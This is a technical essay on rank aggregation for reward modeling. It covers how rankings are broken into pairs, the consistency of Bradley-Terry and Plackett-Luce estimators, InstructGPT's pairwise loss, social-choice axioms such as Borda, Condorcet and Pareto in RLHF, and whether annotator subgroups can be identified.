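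On simulated Plackett-Luce rankings of 10 alternatives, full breaking matched ten iterations of MM on squared error and did slightly better on Kendall correlation. Adjacent breaking did worst on both. On the sushi survey, MM beat full breaking, but the test favored MM because the researchers took MM's own fit to all 5,000 rankings as the truth. Plackett-Luce also fits these data poorly, and estimators that agree on data from a model can converge to different answers when the model is wrong.

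In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, one reviewer called the restriction to full rankings the method's major drawback. The authors replied that top-3 breaking, for example, needs only each voter's first three choices in order. The same reviewer found it strange to compare methods on data that neither fits well, treating one method's solution as the truth. The authors answered that they knew of no public data where they would expect a better fit. Another reviewer pointed out that applications such as combining search engine results have few rankings of many items, whereas the paper studied many rankings of few items. The authors agreed that the method needed testing in that setting.

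RLHF is an extreme case of few rankings and many items, since each prompt has its own responses and often only one ranking. A reviewer also asked for a comparison with gradient descent on the likelihood, the method developers now use to train reward models, but the authors had none.

### Partial rankings and other noise

Breaking incomplete rankings into pairs can give the wrong odds. If each voter marks only the worst of A, B and C, and we record that both of the others beat it, the odds of A over B come out at 2.84, as the table shows. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give a rule for avoiding such errors. They use an item only if the ballot places every other item either above or below it, and then compare it with all the lower items at equal weight. In their example with six items, taking every pair whose order is known yields 13 comparisons,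 of which the rule keeps 6.

Khetan and Oh fit the pairs by maximizing the Bradley-Terry likelihood, as reward modelers do, instead of solving $P\gamma=0$. This treats comparisons from one ranking as independent, which they aren't. Statisticians call the result a composite likelihood or quasi-likelihood. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove that such estimates still converge when the groups of items vary in size, provided the comparisons connect the items well enough. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) describes intermediate methods that break rankings into comparisons between larger sets. These methods take more computation but keep more of the information.

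In 2014, Azari Soufiani and colleagues extended breaking to other noise distributions by replacing the Bradley-Terry win probability with the win probability under the chosen distribution. In simulations with normal noise, 5 alternatives and 200 rankings, full breaking finished about 17 minutes sooner than the 2012 algorithm, and its Kendall correlation was slightly higher.

They also proved that under Plackett-Luce, the only consistent breakings are position-$k$ breakings and their combinations, and that under normal noise, or any symmetric noise that can take any value, only full breaking is consistent. Comparing first place with the rest is therefore consistent only because of the shape of Gumbel noise. Full breaking is consistent for any noise because it records the winner of every pair in every ranking.

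Recovering only the order of the items does not require knowing the noise distribution. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) uses full breaking and ranks items by which of each pair usually wins. When the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, an item wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when its utility is higher. The algorithm needs only an upper bound on the noise variance. The task is harder if people name only the winner, and the amount of data required then depends on how often the least popular item wins.

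### InstructGPT's pairs

The best-known use of full breaking in RLHF is in the training of InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Annotators ranked $K$ responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fitted the reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The consistency test also applies to this loss. For any two responses, the expected loss is lowest when the logistic function of their reward gap equals the share of recorded comparisons between them that the first response wins. If the breaking passes the test, the true reward meets this condition for every pair, so it minimizes the expected loss even when one network produces all the scores, provided the network can represent it.

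Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a more precise result for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. If the rankings follow Plackett-Luce, both InstructGPT's method and maximum likelihood on the whole rankings converge to the true weights, but the whole-ranking estimate has a smaller variance in large samples. In simulations with three random features and 10 to 500 rankings, both methods' errors shrank as the data grew. The whole-ranking estimate was more accurate, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

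When all the responses are equally good, splitting the rankings into pairs increases the variance by about 6% for $K=4$ and 14% for $K=9$, and never by more than a third. A developer could make up for this by collecting proportionally more rankings.

Counting the pairs as independent labels is a bigger mistake. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but if A beats B and B beats C, the result for A against C adds nothing. In the same equal-quality case, the 36 pairs are worth about 11 independent comparisons, so calculating a reward's uncertainty from the raw number of pairs gives a figure that is far too small.

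### Best against worst, or best against random

Developers don't always keep every pair. One option is to train only on the best and worst response in each group, which gives the clearest contrast. Under Plackett-Luce this is first-against-last breaking, and it exaggerates reward gaps. With three responses, the recorded odds of A over B are

$$\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_B}\cdot\frac{\gamma_A+\gamma_C}{\gamma_B+\gamma_C}.$$

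In the example, the odds rise from 2 to 3.5 and the reward gap from 0.69 to 1.25. The order of the responses is still right, but in RLHF the size of the gap matters too. With $\beta=5$, the language model would multiply the odds of producing A over B by 525 instead of 32.

Lowering $\beta$ does not fully correct this, because the exaggeration depends on the third response, C. If C is much better than the other two, the second fraction is close to 1 and has little effect. If C is much worse, the recorded odds are nearly the square of the true odds.

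Pairing the best response with a randomly chosen other response passes the test, because the random choice reduces the number of comparisons between A and B but leaves their odds at 2. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) analyzes both this scheme and the one that pairs the best response with every other response. Neither scheme is consistent under normal noise, so keeping all pairs is safer when annotators have ranked the whole group.

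All of this assumes noisy rankings, in which the weaker response sometimes wins. Some developers create pairs from numerical scores instead. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes work by Guan and colleagues (2025), who used search to estimate the value of steps in a model's reasoning. They paired high-value steps with low-value ones and trained a reward model on the pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss. If the higher score always wins, the data don't limit the size of the reward gap.

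Even so, Guan and colleagues obtained better mathematical reasoning from such pairs than from predicting the values directly. But in earlier experiments on Atari games, neither preferences nor numerical targets were consistently better.

### Training on whole rankings

A developer who has full rankings can use the Plackett-Luce likelihood as the loss instead of breaking the rankings into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two approaches on three simulated robot tasks. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked groups of three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing the task. One reward model learned from the whole rankings and the other from all the pairs in them.

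| Success rate with groups of five | Whole rankings | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 81% | 89% |
| Closing a door | 54% | 47% |
| Pressing a button | 26% | 7% |

None of the nine comparisons, across three tasks and three group sizes, showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Each comparison used only five training runs per method, and standard errors were as high as 22 percentage points. In theory, splitting rankings of three to five equally good items into pairs increases variance by only 4% to 9%, so this experiment had little chance of detecting the effect.

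Katkuri and colleagues also summarize two theoretical papers from 2025 with mixed implications for breaking rankings into pairs. Lee, Yi and Oh showed that longer rankings can reduce the number of queries needed, yet in their experiments a method that broke the rankings into pairs outperformed the Plackett-Luce version. Xu and Kankanhalli found that when some preferences are nearly certain, small changes in them can greatly alter a model's other predictions. Plackett-Luce has this weakness too, but less than the pairwise model does.

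### Where the linear solve stops working

The 2013 algorithm itself does not apply to reward models. It needs a free weight for each alternative, because each row of $P$ sets one alternative's weight. A reward model has no separate weight for each alternative, because one network produces every score.

Giving each response its own weight would not help either. If a prompt has only one ranking, $1 \succ 2 \succ 3$, the random walker moves only to alternatives that beat the current one, so it reaches 1 and stays there, and the solution is $(1, 0, 0)$. Rankings for other prompts can't correct this, because responses to different prompts are never compared.

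Breaking rankings into pairs also loses its speed advantage in reward modeling, where most of the computing goes into running the network on each response. Once the $K$ scores are available, both the Plackett-Luce loss and the pairwise loss take negligible arithmetic.

Consistency also guarantees less in RLHF than in an election, because training can steer the language model toward responses that the comparisons barely cover. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the annotators make. They instead propose choosing by a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the reward of responses with little data. The shortfall then shrinks toward zero as comparisons accumulate.

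## When people disagree: what a single set of scores hides

An estimator can converge to the true scores only if true scores exist. The 2012 and 2013 papers, like standard reward modeling, assume that everyone shares one set of scores and that disagreement is only noise. When people hold different values, training still produces a score for every response, but those scores are the result of combining conflicting opinions in one particular way.

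### The voting rule inside Bradley-Terry training

The Borda score of a response is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another response drawn at random. With unlimited comparisons and a reward that can be set independently for each response, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the key identity behind this result to Ernst Zermelo, who studied tournaments in the 1920s, and give a short proof.

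Write $\sigma$ for the logistic function and $\mathbb{E}_z$ for the average over randomly drawn rivals $z$. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to the reward $r(y)$ is zero, which means

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\Pr(y\succ z)\big]=\text{Borda}(y).$$

This is a moment condition, like those in the 2013 paper. It requires the model's average win rate for $y$ to equal the observed one. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. The argument does not assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

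Suppose 55% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other responses, but B gets the highest reward.

| Response | Majority contests won | Borda score | Fitted reward (A set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 0.225 | −0.99 |

The fitted model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, but it actually wins 45% of the time. With $\beta=5$, the language model would multiply the odds of producing B rather than A by 14.

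Choosing B is defensible because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of people rank A last. Borda's rule favors broadly acceptable responses, and its critics complain that this rewards bland responses over distinctive ones.

The influence of C, which nobody prefers to B, is harder to defend. Without C, A would receive a higher reward than B. B overtakes A once C makes up more than a tenth of the responses drawn for comparison. The order of A and B therefore depends on how often the language model generates C, including any paraphrases of it. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who weight each response by how much of the response space lies closer to it than to any other response. Near-duplicates then share their influence, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness.

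### Overruling a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues test reward learning against two criteria from social choice theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the first gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a reward function of the permitted kind can produce it.

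With free rewards, Bradley-Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. But it fails pairwise majority consistency, as the example shows. When rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, it fails both axioms. Ge and colleagues prove this for a broad class of convex losses that also includes the hinge and exponential losses, even when every annotator ranks every response. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect parameter value in the proof but say it can be corrected.

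The original counterexample has six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that four are enough. Suppose A, B, C and D have the features (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.005). Two-thirds of annotators weight the features by (1, 4) and rank the responses A, B, D, C. The rest weight them by (−1, 0) and rank them D, C, B, A. Everyone prefers D to C, but the best Bradley-Terry fit to all six pairs has weights of about (0.34, 0.19), which give C a higher reward (0) than D (−0.0024).

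D is so close to C that ranking the two correctly hardly lowers the loss. The five disputed comparisons have much larger feature differences, so they determine the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget, in which disagreement penalizes large weights and the comparisons that are common or have large feature differences use up most of the budget.

In this example, the wrong order changes the odds of producing C over D by about 1% when $\beta=5$. The counterexamples in both papers also rely on near-duplicates. They prove that violations can happen but don't show that large ones are common.

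Ge and colleagues first try replacing the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This ensures pairwise majority consistency, but they prove that no linear method that uses only majority choices can always respect unanimous preferences. They then propose leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A response's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score.

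The rule satisfies both criteria, and a computer can apply it efficiently by solving a series of small linear programs. It determines only an order, but RLHF also needs the sizes of the reward gaps. Ge and colleagues present their results as a framework for comparing methods and did not try to outperform existing RLHF.

### Replies to the criticism

RLHF works well even though reward learning violates such basic criteria. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this is because usually only one person labels each pair in practice. They prove that Bradley-Terry training satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks any Condorcet winner first when every pair has exactly one label and each response's reward can be set independently.

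However, the guarantee concerns the recorded labels, and one label is weak evidence of what the majority thinks. In the example with 55% and 45%, suppose a different random annotator judges each pair. A wins both its comparisons only 30% of the time, B wins both of its own 45% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 25% of the time. Across many similar prompts, a network that can't tell the prompts apart would average the labels and return to the Borda order.

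When a pair of responses has several labels, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority's choice. They prove that this method ranks responses by Copeland score and satisfies Pareto optimality and the majority criteria. Their proof assumes unrestricted rewards, so it does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Ge and colleagues, which concerns linear rewards.

Replacing individual labels with majority votes treats a 51% majority like a 99% one. Small panels also often get close contests wrong. A vote of three annotators, for example, would back A over B only 57% of the time. The method also brings back the problem of unbounded scores, because a Condorcet winner never loses a majority vote.

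Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer, can still violate Pareto optimality by contradicting unanimous preferences. Their counterexamples use more responses as the model becomes more flexible, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A network flexible enough to give every response in a fixed set its own reward would satisfy Pareto optimality within that set, but not necessarily for new responses.

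They get a positive result by changing the data instead. If comparisons point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length, then under suitable assumptions a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those on unseen pairs, though pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons are unlikely to be so evenly spread, so Hollender and Kraiczy suggest studying how to select or reweight them.

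They also argue that Pareto optimality matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Three principles may well favor the same response in a pair, but hundreds of annotators will seldom all prefer the same one.

Nasipuri and colleagues impose the criteria directly. They add a separate correction to each response's linear reward and find the smallest total correction that makes the rewards obey unanimous and majority preferences. When majorities form a cycle, they drop enough majority preferences to break it. The corrections don't extend to new responses, so a developer would use only the linear part, and a second version of the method also penalizes mistakes in that part. On a dataset that identifies each annotator, the linear part from this second version had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model, but it isn't guaranteed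 to have none.

Some disagreements don't fit any single set of scores. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider three responses where two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. A Bradley-Terry fit would need a reward gap of $\ln 2$ at each step, but the three gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The model can't represent the cycle if its features don't distinguish all the responses, and adding richer features exposes the cycle without making it any easier to fit.

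In their experiments, the loss was often lowest with features of intermediate richness. Disagreement alone can't explain this, because any reward computed from coarse features can also be computed from finer ones that contain them. Limited data or imperfect training probably contributed.

### Separating the model from the decision

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia partly answered the objection in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (2014), long before the debate about RLHF. They separate the statistical model of how votes arise from the decision the group has to make. The designer also specifies a loss, which measures how bad each decision would be for each possible truth. The method uses the votes to calculate the probability of each possible truth, then chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss.

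Maximum likelihood is a special case of the framework when there is a finite list of possible truths. It results from treating them all as equally likely beforehand and choosing a loss of 0 for naming the right one and 1 for naming any other. Under this loss, a near miss counts as much as a complete error. A designer can replace the loss and keep the model.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues derive two rules for choosing a winner, using the Mallows model and Condorcet's model. The loss is 0 if the chosen alternative is truly best and 1 otherwise. Both rules treat all voters equally, and raising a winning alternative on someone's ballot never hurts it. But both can reject a Condorcet winner, and even an alternative that more than half of the voters rank first. Separating the decision from the model therefore doesn't by itself ensure that a rule satisfies the majority criteria.

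The framework also assumes a shared truth. The 2014 paper judges decisions against a true ranking and explicitly sets aside research that judges them by voters' own utilities. In the 55–45 example, the truth is that two groups want different things. The formal definition could describe this if a designer let the unknown truth be a list of groups, with their sizes and utilities, and let the loss be the welfare that a decision forgoes. But the 2014 paper doesn't develop this, and the designer would need data that show both how strongly people feel and which groups exist.

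Rankings alone don't show how strong people's preferences are. Suppose everyone in the example values their favorite response at 1 and their least favorite at 0. A's average value is then 0.55. If A's supporters value B at 0.9, B's average is 0.945, and B is much better. If they value B at 0.1, the rankings stay the same, but B's average is 0.505 and A is better.

Noisy choices carry some information about strength of preference, but Halpern and colleagues explain that average win rates still can't identify the response with the highest welfare when annotators differ. They also describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the language model on pairwise win rates without a reward model. In the example, this method would choose A if nothing held the language model close to its starting point. Its worst-case guarantee on welfare is essentially the best possible among methods that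 use only anonymous pairwise choices.

### Groups that the data cannot reveal

Suppose that half of the population ranks A over B over C, and the other half ranks C over B over A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent and answered at random. Bradley-Terry training gives all three responses the same reward. A separate variance for each response doesn't help, because equal means predict a 50–50 split whatever the variances are. The same happens with any number of responses if two equally large groups have exactly opposite scores.

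Full rankings would distinguish these two cases, since the divided population produces only two of the six possible rankings. But even full rankings are sometimes not enough to identify the groups. A mixture model, which gives each group its own scores, is identifiable if no two different sets of groups produce the same distribution of rankings.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of $k$ groups is not identifiable when there are $2k-1$ alternatives or fewer, so three alternatives are too few for two groups. The paper's construction gives the following pair of populations, where B and C always split the remaining weight equally.

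| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 70% of people; A's weight is 0.4 | 80% of people; A's weight is 0.6 |
| Smaller group | 30% of people; A's weight is 0.8 | 20% of people; A's weight is 0.2 |
| A comes first, second, third | 52%, 29%, 19% | 52%, 29%, 19% |

The two populations give every ranking of A, B and C the same probability. Both groups in the first population like A best, but in the second, a fifth of people prefer B to A and C to A, each by two to one. Even an unlimited number of rankings of these three alternatives could not show whether that dissatisfied fifth exists.

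The proof generalizes this example. When all alternatives except A have equal weights, a ranking's probability depends only on A's position. With $2k-1$ alternatives, $2k-1$ probabilities therefore describe each group, one for each position A can take. Any $2k$ such lists of probabilities are linearly dependent, and Zhao and colleagues show that $k$ of the coefficients in the linear relation are positive and $k$ are negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two different mixtures with the same distribution over rankings.

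They apply the result to an earlier study that found four voting blocs in an Irish election with five candidates. A model with four groups needs at least eight candidates to be identifiable, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

Groups become easier to identify with more alternatives. Two groups are always identifiable from full rankings of four alternatives. With six or more, up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$ groups are generically identifiable, where $m$ is the number of alternatives. That is 2 groups with six alternatives and 24 with ten. Generic identifiability is a weaker property because it allows exceptions, but they make up a vanishingly small part of the possible parameter values.

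Zhao, Villamil and Xia (2018), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models*, prove the same negative result for symmetric noise, such as the normal distribution, so the difficulty isn't limited to Gumbel noise. They also prove generic identifiability for any noise that can take every value, provided the number of alternatives is at least six and at least $4k-2$.

Partial rankings reveal less than full rankings. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, study data in which some people rank their top $l_1$ alternatives and others rank sets of $l_2$ alternatives. A mixture of $k$ groups is not identifiable if $l_1+l_2\le 2k-1$. Two groups are therefore not identifiable from everyone's first choice and the win rate of every pair, let alone from the win rates by themselves. They are identifiable if people rank their top three alternatives,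 or if the data combine top-two rankings with pairwise comparisons.

These results concern alternatives whose scores can vary independently. A reward model instead shares its weights across prompts, so one annotator's choices on different prompts can provide evidence about the same values. With anonymous labels, the developer loses this advantage because they can't tell which choices came from the same person.

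### Asking for a little more

Recording which annotator made each comparison can be enough to distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one. When each person compares A with B and then B with C, everyone in the divided population who chooses A over B also chooses B over C. If people answer at random, only half of those who choose A over B do. Asking each person for the best of the three also works, because nobody in the divided population chooses B, but a third of an indifferent population does.

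Halpern and colleagues describe recent theorems that generalize both ideas. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study linear models in which annotators have different weights. The second group uses moments of the voter distribution. One comparison per annotator isn't enough to determine which of two responses is better under a fairness-minded objective. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of annotator types. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar result for best-of-three choices. These theorems go further than those on Plackett-Luce mixtures because they rest on stronger assumptions about the structure of people's utilities. They establish what could in principle be learned from enough data, but real annotators may not fit the assumptions.

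A developer who has only anonymous pairwise data can still limit how large each group could be. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group people by their favorite response and work out which group sizes are compatible with the data. Everyone whose favorite is A prefers it to every other response, so A's group can't be larger than A's lowest win rate. In the 55–45 example, the three groups can be at most 55%, 45% and 0%. Since the shares must add up to 100%, those are their exact sizes. In the evenly divided example, the data show only that no group exceeds 50%.

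Kim and colleagues use these limits to train a language model that produces each group's favorite roughly in proportion to the group's size. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, ordinary RLHF and Nash learning would always produce a response with 51% support rather than one with 49%. But the proportional method depends only on people's first choices. In the 55–45 example, an exactly proportional model would produce A 55% of the time, even though 45% of people like it least and everyone ranks B first or second.
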